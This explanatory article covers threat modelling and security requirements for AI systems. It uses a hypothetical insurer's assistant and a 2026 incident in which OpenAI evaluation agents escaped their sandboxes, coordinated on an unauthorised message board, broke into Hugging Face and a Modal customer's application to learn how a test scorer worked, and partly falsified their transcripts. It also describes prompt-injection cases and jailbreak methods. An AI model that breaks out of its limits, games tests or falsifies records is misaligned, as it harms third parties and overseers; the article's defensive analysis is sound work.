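# How rising adoption and new attack classes change security requirements for AI systems

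## Attacks, controls and security requirements: the basic terms

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the people who rely on them, from anyone who wants to steal from, damage or misuse them. It takes most of its vocabulary from computer security, which is decades older, and adds terms for attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model processes its input.

A security requirement is a testable statement of what a system must withstand or must never allow, for instance that no user can obtain another user's records. An organisation normally checks an AI system against a list of these requirements before putting it into service. A system that passes may fail the same requirement a year later, even if nobody has retrained the model or rewritten the code. More people may be using it, someone may have given it access to a more valuable database, or a researcher may have published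 an attack that was unknown when the system was tested. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment, and that the assessment may change once new attacks appear.

### Assets, controls and what is left over

A recruiter's screening tool can illustrate these terms. The recruiter gives a language model each applicant's CV and asks it to score the CV against the job requirements.

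An asset is anything of value that an attacker could steal, damage or misuse. The screening tool has at least two: the applicants' personal data and the integrity of the ranking. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting from assets and counts users' trust among them, on the grounds that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets. An attacker is anyone who tries to steal, damage or misuse an asset, whether a professional or an applicant who badly wants an interview.

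A threat model is a written account of the assets, who might attack them, what those attackers can do, and which routes they could use. One entry for the screening tool would describe an applicant who can write anything in a CV but cannot see the recruiter's instructions or the scores. The recruiter can derive from that entry the requirement that hidden text in a CV must not raise its score.

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Stripping invisible text from CVs is a preventive control, and an alert on suspiciously high scores is a detective one. Having a person read every shortlisted CV before anyone gets an interview limits the damage when the other controls fail.

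The attack surface is all the routes by which an attacker can influence the system, such as the upload form, the staff login page, and an applicant's portfolio site if the tool fetches it. Exposure is a broader term for how much could be lost and by how many routes, given how widely people use the system and what it is allowed to access. A tool that ranks CVs for one vacancy has little exposure, but the same tool has much more if it works for three hundred employers and sends the interview invitations itself.

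Expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by the loss it would cause. With made-up figures, a 10% chance per year of a manipulated CV leading to a bad hire that costs £40,000 gives an expected loss of £4,000 a year. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after the chosen controls are in place. If the human reader reduces the chance to 2%, the residual risk is £800 a year.

Microsoft argues that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood gives false comfort for very large systems, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. This objection is fair if the probability is per interaction. It is much weaker if the probability covers a period such as a year, because the calculation then includes the volume of use. At 10,000 interactions a month, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about once in eight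 years, while at three billion a day it occurs 3,000 times a day. The objection still holds in part, because small probabilities are hard to estimate and a ruinous loss isn't tolerable just because it is rare.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-built conventional software keeps instructions and data apart. Software that mixes them can be vulnerable to attacks such as SQL injection. For years, attackers could type commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into an ordinary field on a web page and have the database run them, because programmers had pasted the field's contents straight into their own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the field's contents separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret those contents as a command.

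In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent cure. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page or CV the system has fetched all arrive in that one sequence. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instructions.

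Developers try to mark the boundaries with tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which tags assign each stretch of text a role: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, or the output of a tool. Each role carries a level of authority. The model should treat a tool's output as information and never follow instructions in it.

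Ye and colleagues then tested whether the tags determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tags from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the tags. The researchers applied them to a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the model's reasoning text an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The model's internal representation depended on the style of the text, and the tags made almost no difference.

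A classifier trained on a model's activations shows what information they contain, which isn't quite the same as what the model uses. But the model's behaviour suggests that it does use this information. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly work by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why they do badly against unfamiliar ones.

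For a system that only produces text, the direct damage from all this is bad text. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The software around the model uses its output to select a function (send an email, query a database), runs the function, and puts the result into the next prompt, and the loop repeats. Each result adds text to the stream, and some of that text may come from strangers. An attacker can also try to operate each tool through the model, so David C puts the potential impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance on agents, covers the increased attack surface and the risks of privilege under separate headings.

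### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and older attacks

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often in a document or web page, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison named it in 2022. His series of posts *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) gives a harmless example and a harmful one. In the harmless example, a translation app consists of a one-sentence instruction to translate whatever follows into French, and a user asks for a pirate poem in Spanish instead and gets it. In the harmful example, someone asks an assistant to summarise their recent email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and then delete it.

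A jailbreak is an input with which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. When a prompt injection is hidden in an email or web page, the attacker is a third party who may never have logged in to the system, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the user is often the victim. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. Under his test, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

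The categories overlap. The pirate poem is an injection that comes from the user and bypasses no safeguard, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers using jailbreak techniques inside injected documents. The distinction still matters for writing requirements, because a requirement against jailbreaks limits what the model may produce for any user who asks, while a requirement against injection limits what a stranger's text may cause the system to do. A firm whose only users are trusted staff might care little about jailbreaks but a great deal about injection.

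How much harm an injection can do depends on the system around the model. In October 2025, researchers at Meta proposed a rule based on three properties of an agent: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Until someone can reliably detect injections, they would let an agent have at most two of these properties in a session unless a person supervises it. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that "sensitive" was meant to cover any system that matters, so an agent without that property could act only somewhere like a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes have no outside effect.

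Three other kinds of attack predate chatbots. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of a model's training data, perhaps to make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. In model extraction, an attacker works out details of a model's architecture or parameters, typically by sending it chosen queries. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it, as when a model classifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

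The terms instance, technique and class describe attacks at increasing levels of generality. An instance is a single attack, such as one hidden sentence in one CV. A technique is a method that anyone can repeat, such as writing instructions in white text on a white background. A class, such as prompt injection, is a family of techniques that exploit the same weakness. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) points out that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, so a count of blocked instances is a poor measure of protection against the class.

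### Two reasons why requirements change

One reason is that exposure grows as the system gains users, data or permissions. SQL injection is the standard precedent. People first described it in the 1990s, but by David C's account the attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. He fears the same will happen as companies embed generative AI in most of their applications.

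The other reason is that people discover new classes of attack, or known ones become easier to carry out. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve others, which Willison summarises, is the clearest demonstration so far. It tests adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence they face, on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text as data, let through 28% of fixed, prewritten attacks and 99% of automated adaptive ones. A group of 500 human attackers competing for $20,000 beat every defence they faced.

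Only the attacks changed between the two rounds of testing; they improved while the defences stayed the same. However, the attackers could try repeatedly, which might get them detected in a live service. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

Making a known attack easier to carry out matters as much as inventing a new one. Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up through a series of harmless-looking messages, began as a manual attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that its inventors then automated it with a second language model, so it no longer needed a person to carry it out.

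Majumdar and Chavan offer notation that makes the difference between the two causes precise. Let X be the set of attack instances that the system currently admits, and D the set against which its defence is effective. The attacks that still work are those in X that are not in D; call them V. New permissions, new data sources and longer inputs enlarge X, so V can grow even if every old control works as well as before. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate, needs a model that accepts long prompts. Growing knowledge, on the other hand, can leave V exactly as it was. The attacks in it worked all along, and now somebody knows how to find them. (A careless update can also shrink D, for example when further training undoes earlier safety training, but in that case the system itself has changed.)

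### An invented example: the insurer's assistant

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. A hypothetical insurer introduces an assistant built on a language model and extends it in stages, as advised, but gradually stops limiting it to low-risk tasks.

At stage A, 50 employees use the assistant. It answers their questions from a fixed set of documents.

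At stage B, 2,000 employees use it. It now also reads customers' emails and customers' records.

At stage C, the assistant serves all of the insurer's customers directly and can issue refunds up to a set limit. It uses the same language model as at stage A.

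## How a threat model for an AI system is built and revised

The insurer's assistant runs on the same language model at all three stages, so testing the model alone would give the same result at each stage. The stages differ in who can reach the model and what its output triggers, and a threat model has to record both. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine borrows four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of good practice for ordinary software: what is the team building, what could go wrong, how will the team respond, and was that response good enough? A team can work through these questions in seven steps, from listing assets to writing requirements. The example used here is Stage B of the insurer's project.

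### From assets to requirements

The team first lists its assets, which at stage B include customers' records and the accuracy of the summaries employees rely on. Microsoft recommends asking at this point which actions the system should never take, whatever the benefit. The insurer might answer that the assistant should never send anything to an address outside the company.

Next, the team draws the data flows, showing who sends text to the system, which programs add to the prompt, where the output goes, and what the system stores. Microsoft advises drawing the system as it really runs, because design documents simplify it. The software that assembles the prompt from instructions, retrieved text and memory deserves the most care, because unexamined assumptions about trust tend to accumulate there. The insurer's drawing would show an email arriving from outside, a database lookup, a prompt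 that combines both with an employee's question, and a summary on the employee's screen.

The team then marks every point where text from people it doesn't trust joins text that it does trust. In attacks specific to agents, malicious data enters through the value returned by a call to another program. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) therefore identifies the entry point by the name of the call, the source file and the line number. The paper uses this to trace incidents afterwards, but a team can check the same calls in advance. At the insurer, the team marks the call that fetches an email. The database lookup is easier to miss, but it needs a mark too because customers wrote some of the fields, such as the description of a claim.

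The next step is to name the attackers. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attacker by position (an outsider, a legitimate user with limited access, or a supplier of components), knowledge of the system, goal and persistence. Chu also lists six parties that a designer might wrongly assume are honest: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers, and the "environment", which covers anyone able to put content where the agent will read it. One of the insurer's entries could be a stranger who can send any number of emails, sees only the insurer's replies, and wants another customer's data. Microsoft would add accidents, such as an employee acting on a wrong summary that nobody tampered with. Showing the original email beside the summary may help with both attacks and accidents.

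The team lists possible attacks by asking what each attacker could make happen at each marked point. For example, the stranger might hide an instruction in an email telling the assistant to describe a suspicious claim as routine, or to include details from someone else's file.

The team then ranks the threats. Microsoft proposes ranking them by impact and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Staff can handle a rare but severe failure by hand, whereas a frequent failure needs an automatic control. But a team with thirty severe threats and only enough money to address ten still needs some estimate of likelihood to choose among them.

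Finally, the team turns the highest-ranked entries into requirements that someone can test, such as "The database returns only the record of the customer whose file the employee has open." Ordinary code enforces this rule, so a reviewer can read the code and a tester can try to break it, and the rule holds whatever the model outputs. "The assistant must resist prompt injection" is a poor requirement because no test could settle whether the assistant meets it.

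A requirement on the model's own behaviour has to be statistical. Suppose the insurer decides that at most one hostile email in 1,000 may alter a summary. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, that chance falls below 5% at about 3,000 trials, so the team needs about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to claim with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. The result applies only to emails like those in the test, and an attacker who adapts to the defence will write different ones. Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues broke twelve published defences by adapting their attacks. It therefore makes sense to place the most important requirements on the code around the model where possible.

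### STRIDE, ATLAS, the OWASP lists and MAESTRO

Several published aids help with these steps, and each covers only part of the work.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, is a list of six threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team goes through its data-flow diagram and asks whether each threat could occur at each element. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but objects that it lacks the scope for data poisoning, other attacks on machine-learning models, and interactions between agents. The objection is only partly fair, because poisoning training data is a form of tampering, and an email that makes the assistant reveal another customer's record causes information disclosure.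 STRIDE names the harms well enough, but its six categories would not lead a team to think of an email as a source of instructions.

MITRE ATLAS is most useful when a team is listing possible attacks. It is a growing catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and modelled on its older ATT&CK catalogue for conventional attacks. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, so it gives less help with attacks that are foreseeable but not yet recorded.

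OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has one top ten for applications built on language models and another for agents. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), the agent list appeared in December 2025, with the hijacking of an agent's goal as the top threat and the poisoning of persistent memory as a separate risk. The lists are deliberately short, which makes them practical as a first check. However, *Bad Memory* notes that the agent list gives no method for evaluating attacks in which an instruction planted in an agent's memory during one session takes effect in a later one. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 security test cases, doesn't provide one either, because it confines each attack to a single task.

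MAESTRO is Huang's own framework, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

- the foundation model
- data operations
- the software framework for building agents
- deployment infrastructure
- evaluation and monitoring
- security and compliance
- the wider ecosystem of agents and users

Huang lists threats for each layer, such as a tampered software image under infrastructure or a manipulated benchmark under evaluation. A team can use the layers to find parts it might otherwise leave out of the drawing, so Infosecurity Magazine recommends MAESTRO for describing the system, and ATLAS and OWASP for working out what can go wrong. But the lists are long. A team at stage A would have to read past entries on rigged agent marketplaces and manipulated pricing, and would still have to rank the threats itself.

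Chang and colleagues graded the coverage of these aids on seven dimensions. They gave ATLAS a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for lifecycle and for supply chain, and a "no" for content safety, agents and tools, media other than text, and what they call unified integration. OWASP's lists got the same grades, except for a "partial" on agents and tools. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues got a "yes" for lifecycle and a "partial" for everything else. Cisco's own framework got a "yes" on all seven. The comparison didn't include MAESTRO.

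Cisco was promoting that framework when it chose the dimensions and graded its own work. One dimension, unified integration, comes close to restating the product's name. The grades also don't capture a drawback of wide coverage: Cisco's taxonomy contains 112 subtechniques, far more than the insurer could usefully discuss at stage A. The written criticisms are more informative than the grades. Chang and colleagues find the OWASP lists hard to translate into controls, and Chu's survey provides a different kind of evidence for this.

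### Attacks that share a label but need different defences

Chu reviewed 116 papers and sorted attacks by the part of the system they exploit. As a check, Chu compared the defence that an OWASP label suggests for each of five documented attacks with the defence that the attack requires.

Two of the five come from real incidents. In one, an email tool called Postmark MCP secretly copied an agent's outgoing messages to an outsider. In the other, malicious project files caused GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to run an attacker's code. Chu labels both "insecure plugin design", for which the natural remedy is to audit and sign software packages. For the email tool, Chu instead recommends checking the tool's description against an approved version before the agent loads it. Signing packages does not contain a malicious file that has already arrived, so for Copilot the remedy is to isolate what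 the tool returns and mark the contents of files as untrusted.

The label "prompt injection" similarly covers attacks that need different controls. Chu applies it to a jailbreak that one agent passes on to another, and to an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an attacker has optimised to make a model comply. Authentication between agents helps only with the relayed jailbreak, and adversarial training of the model helps only with the suffix.

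Labels misdirect controls because organisations use them to track what they have done. A team installs an input filter, ticks off prompt injection, and moves its remaining budget to an attack label it hasn't ticked off. The relayed jailbreak still works because it arrives through an agent's normal interface as a legitimate message, and people are less likely to look for it once prompt injection is ticked off. If the filter performs badly in a test, the team may even buy a second one while spending nothing on the relayed jailbreak.

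The evidence for this is thin in places. Chu did the sorting alone, chose the closest OWASP label where the official documents didn't mention an attack, and used the 2023 edition of the list for language models, which predates the list for agents. The comparison is also inconsistent about a memory-poisoning attack, which is labelled prompt injection in the caption but training-data poisoning in the entry itself, leaving two solid pairs. However, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), which compares defences across three agent platforms, reports the same pattern. Within one category of attack, a defence that catches dangerous code misses attacks written in natural language, because these pass its pattern checks.

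Chu also states a theorem that a defence that reads only one layer's input has no power to detect an attack that leaves that input unchanged. This is nearly true by definition, and real layers overlap more than the theorem assumes. A poisoned memory, for example, eventually reaches the model as text in the prompt, where an input filter could read it. Still, the theorem is a good reason to check whether each control in a threat model reads the data that the attack changes.

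### The insurer's threat model at three stages

The table applies the procedure to the whole of the insurer's project. Each row contains only what is new at that stage.

| Stage | New assets | New routes | New attackers | New requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 employees, fixed documents | Internal documents; correct answers | Employees' questions; edits to the documents | A dishonest employee | Only signed-in employees can use the assistant. All 50 may read every document. Only the documents' owner can change them. An employee checks each answer before acting on it. |
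| B: 2,000 employees, customers' emails and records | Customers' personal data; fair handling of claims | Incoming emails; record fields that customers fill in | Anyone who can send an email; an employee who looks up customers without a reason | A request can reach only the record of the customer whose file the employee has open. The assistant has no means of sending data outside the company. |
| C: all customers, refunds up to a limit | Refund money; customers' accounts | Public chat; the refund function | Any customer; a thief with a stolen login; an organised group | A customer's session can reach only that customer's record. The payment system rejects a refund that exceeds the limit, repeats an earlier one, or goes to a new bank account. Refunds stop for review when the daily total passes a cap. |

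All four stage A requirements become inadequate, in different ways. The rule that only signed-in employees can use the assistant is the most misleading, because at stage B a tester without an account still can't get in. The team wrote the rule to keep outsiders' text away from the model, but outsiders can now send it text by email without signing in. At stage C the insurer drops the rule because customers are now users.

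Letting every user read every document worked at stage A because the documents were harmless. It would be unsafe at stage B, with 2,000 employees and all the customers' records, so each request needs a permission check. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent should hold permissions only for the task at hand instead of inheriting all of its user's permissions. A hostile email then can't make the agent use a claims manager's broad access to reach an unrelated file.

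The rule about who may change the documents fails at stage B, because every customer who writes an email changes what the assistant reads. The employee is still supposed to check each answer at stage B, but may stop opening the emails after seeing hundreds of good summaries. At stage C, no employee checks the answer before the payment is made.

The stage B ban on sending data outside the company also fails at stage C, because an assistant that talks to customers has to send data out. The insurer has to replace the ban with a rule about whose data can go to whom. The assistant now takes untrusted input, reaches private data and can change things, three properties that Meta's researchers would not combine in an agent without human supervision. A second model could approve the refunds, but Gekker and colleagues warn that this is a weaker safeguard than a second person, because models trained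 on similar data are likely to share blind spots and may fall for the same malicious input.

The daily cap on total refunds is needed because the limit applies to each refund separately. If the limit is £50 and a customer discovers a trick that works in 2,000 conversations, the insurer loses £100,000 even though every payment is within the limit.

### Events that should trigger a revision

The insurer had two obvious times to revise its threat model, because stages B and C each began with a decision. Many changes are harder to notice. Five kinds of event should prompt a revision, and each affects a different part of the threat model.

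A new tool or permission changes the data flows, so the team has to redo nearly everything from the drawing onwards. Gekker and colleagues suggest requiring a formal review when an agent gains the ability to modify live systems, use external APIs or create further agents. Giving the insurer's assistant a memory would also warrant a review, because a single email could then influence conversations for months.

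New users mainly affect the list of possible attackers. Even if the assistant's functions stay the same, a requirement written for 50 colleagues may not suit 2,000 employees, some of them temporary staff.

Statistical requirements need to be tested again when the model changes. The insurer's 3,000 trials tested the old model, so the result doesn't apply to its replacement, even if the supplier describes the new version as safer. The refund limit needs no new test because ordinary code in the payment system enforces it. This is another reason to prefer requirements on ordinary code, particularly if a supplier updates the model on its own schedule.

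A new class of attack can emerge without any change to the system diagram, the users or the model. The team then asks whether the new method works at any of the points marked on the diagram.

After an incident at another organisation, the team should do a similar check, this time knowing that the attack works in practice. It should ask which assumption failed there and whether its own threat model contains the same one.

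Updating a threat model in response to a system change or a new attack depends on somebody noticing the event. An organisation can make that more likely by adding a threat model review to its process for approving changes, so that a new tool can't go live until the owner of the threat model has signed off. Some changes will bypass that process, and new attacks don't go through it, so the organisation still needs to review the threat model at fixed intervals.

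### The organisation's own agent as a source of attack

Gekker and colleagues argue that a threat model should cover attacks by an organisation's own agent on the infrastructure it runs on, as well as attacks by people. Such an agent is difficult to defend against because it has an employee's broad, legitimate access but, like an outside attacker, can act on a scale that overwhelms the labour-intensive methods organisations use to monitor employees. They mostly consider agents that somebody else is directing, for instance through prompt injection, but add that most of the same work would help if a model began to attack without direction. Some of them work for Irregular and Watertight AI, and they disclose that these companies sell the kind of services the paper recommends.

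An incident at OpenAI in July 2026, the month that agenda appeared, was of the undirected kind. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended the agents' sandboxes to prevent internet access and contact between agents, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained both. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, though no human had told them to attack either.

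METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. A threat model that lists only people who want money, secrets or revenge would omit a capable agent with an unsolvable task, a great deal of computing time, and a shared service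 it can reach.

METR's findings have limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The review did not cover OpenAI's remedies, so the account of what OpenAI has changed since comes from the company.

An internal team had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed, but the people leading the response didn't know the significance of the agents' communication. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Each of these signs contradicted an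 assumption the sandbox depended on, so each was a reason to revise the threat model. OpenAI handled the outage as a fault to repair, and now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

The threat model also needed to cover the test environment. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards of its public products to these evaluations. It was not running its monitors of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

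Several requirements followed:

- **Isolation.** Workloads that run code written by a model, or other untrusted code, get more isolated sandboxes.
- **Outbound access.** A compromise of one workload or one supporting service must not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Monitoring.** Chain-of-thought monitoring is compulsory for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
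- **Response.** After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists regular automated security testing and a centralised incident-response process among the planned measures.

The rule on outbound access is testable because a tester can take control of one component and check what it can reach. "More isolated" is too vague to test until OpenAI specifies the isolation. Under the monitoring rule, a tester can check whether a monitor is running, but the rule's value depends on the records being genuine. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. A stricter requirement would keep the authoritative record where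 the agent can't alter it.

The insurer's assistant is unlikely to attack another company, but it might issue refunds nobody requested if its instructions reward it for closing complaints quickly. The stage C limits would still apply, because the payment system enforces them whether the request comes from a fraudster or from the assistant itself.

### How far ordinary threat modelling suffices

A security engineer could reasonably object that little of this is new. Assets, data flows, trust boundaries and attackers all come from ordinary threat modelling, and most of the requirements in the insurer's table concern access control and payment limits. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* partly supports this objection. It classes some risks on OWASP's agent list (remote code execution, privilege escalation and supply-chain integrity) as inherited from traditional software, and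 puts others, such as social engineering and insider threats, outside the application. It attributes all attacks on the agent's own functions to indirect prompt injection or the poisoning of memory or context. This division is plausible, but the paper uses it to define its scope and doesn't measure it. The OpenAI incident also supports the objection, because the agents exploited both software flaws and exposed credentials, which ordinary threat models have always included.

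A team that consulted only catalogues of AI-specific attacks would miss much of the danger. The threat-modelling method used for conventional software also applies to AI systems, as do most of the security controls.

The assumption that reading text is safe does not carry over from conventional software to language models. In conventional software, an engineer can validate input at a boundary and treat it as data from then on. A language model may still treat a customer's email as an instruction after the email has passed every format check. The engineer therefore has to trace that text through every later prompt, summary and stored memory, including places where a conventional diagram would show only trusted components exchanging data.

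Security engineers have long accepted residual risk in ordinary systems, so Microsoft exaggerates when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, whereas AI threat modelling aims to limit the damage. The contrast does hold for prompt injection, which has no complete fix, unlike SQL injection. The insurer therefore has to assume that some hostile email will eventually succeed, and write requirements that limit what the assistant can do after that.

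## How wider adoption changes who attacks and what an attack costs

The insurer's threat model names more possible attackers at stage C than at stage A. Whether those people would bother to attack is an economic question. The usual argument that they would has three premises:

1. Attackers seek a return on their time and money.
2. That return rises with the number of targets they can reach and the value of each one.
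3. Wider adoption of a system raises both.

If all three hold, attackers will eventually exploit a weakness that they ignored when few people used the system. A pilot without attacks is then poor evidence of security, because the pilot may have been too small to be worth attacking.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker spends F developing a method and then tries it on n targets. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability s, and each success brings in v. The expected profit is n(sv − k) − F. If sv is larger than k, this is positive once n exceeds F/(sv − k).

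The insurer's stage C assistant pays refunds of up to £50. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a thief spends £20,000 finding a trick that makes it pay and writing software to repeat the trick through stolen logins. Each attempt costs 10p and one in a hundred succeeds, so an attempt brings in 50p on average, or 40p after costs. The thief must try 50,000 customers' accounts to break even, so the attack is worth making on an insurer with 300,000 customers but not on one with 30,000, even if both have the same weakness.

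The second premise fails if sv is smaller than k. At 60p per attempt the thief loses 10p each time, so a larger insurer only means a larger loss. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm each year although many have weak security. An attacker who targets people in bulk has to make a profit on average over everyone, including those on whom the attack fails, because he has no cheap way to pick out the profitable victims. For example, a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield.

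Attackers may also make little money from the valuable things they steal. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes an article that describes cybercrime as a business with slim profits and ruthless competition, in which stolen card numbers sell for pennies on the dollar because they are hard to turn into cash. The v in the formula is what the attacker can realise, which may be far below what the victim loses. An attacker who obtains a refund already has money, but a stolen claims file could do a customer great harm and still sell for very little.

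The first premise holds for criminals who work at scale, but other attackers have other motives. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) lists curiosity and bragging rights alongside vandalism, data theft and hijacking computers to send spam. Researchers broke into Macs at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011, when few criminals bothered with them, and the Mac's reputation for security made success more prestigious. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to pass a test. Spies and rivals may want one particular file, in which case n is 1 and v alone can cover the cost of the attack. Being small doesn't protect a pilot system that has ten users and holds the documents for a planned merger. Low adoption mainly keeps away attackers who need many victims, and those are the attackers that growth adds.

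As for the third premise, adoption raises n only if the same attack works on many of the systems. A hundred firms that buy the same product are one large target, but they may be a hundred small targets if each builds its own assistant with different tools and rules. The average value can also fall as a technology spreads, if later adopters use it for less important work.

### O'Donnell's prediction about Macs

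In the 2000s, criminals wrote a great deal of malware (malicious software) for Windows and almost none for Apple's Macs. O'Donnell (2008), then at the security company Cloudmark, proposed a short game-theoretic model to predict if and when that would change, by calculating the level of adoption at which attackers would start targeting Macs.

In the model, every computer is worth the same to an attacker, all Windows users run antivirus software that stops a share p of attacks, and Mac users run none. Let m be the Mac's share of all computers. Attacking Windows then succeeds on (1 − p)(1 − m) of all computers, and attacking Macs succeeds on m. Attackers gain by switching to Macs when m > (1 − p)(1 − m), which rearranges to m > (1 − p)/(2 − p).

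For p = 0.8, O'Donnell's own assumption, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or one-sixth. An April 2012 article on MacSurfer, a Mac news site, writes the equation for the share of other computers and gets five-sixths, which is the same result. SecurityBrief UK also has O'Donnell's one-sixth prediction, quoted by a writer who suspected that game theory was making an arbitrary figure look respectable.

Criminals took a serious interest in Macs in spring 2011. A fake antivirus program called MacDefender stole users' credit card details, and a kit for making Mac malware, Weyland-Yutani BOT, went on sale. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* linked the kit to O'Donnell's prediction. In April 2012 a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. Whether Macs had reached O'Donnell's threshold when these attacks happened depended on the measure, but they were below it on any worldwide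 measure. Engadget cites a 9.7% share of sales in late 2010, but between 11.7% and 17.6% of web use in several countries, including the United States. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, puts the worldwide share in 2011 at just over 5%. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) puts the share at the time of Flashback at about 11%.

O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed, which made Windows less attractive to attackers. The article on MacSurfer uses 93% for p, the worst result in a test of antivirus products that March, which gives a threshold of 6.5%. But the best product in the same test detected 99.7%, which gives a threshold of 0.3%. Macs had been above that for years without a mass attack. The test also measured detection on 300,000 samples that the testers had already collected, whereas p in the model is the detection rate for new variants. If reasonable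 values of p can put the threshold anywhere from 0.3% to 17%, the model can't predict when attackers will switch.

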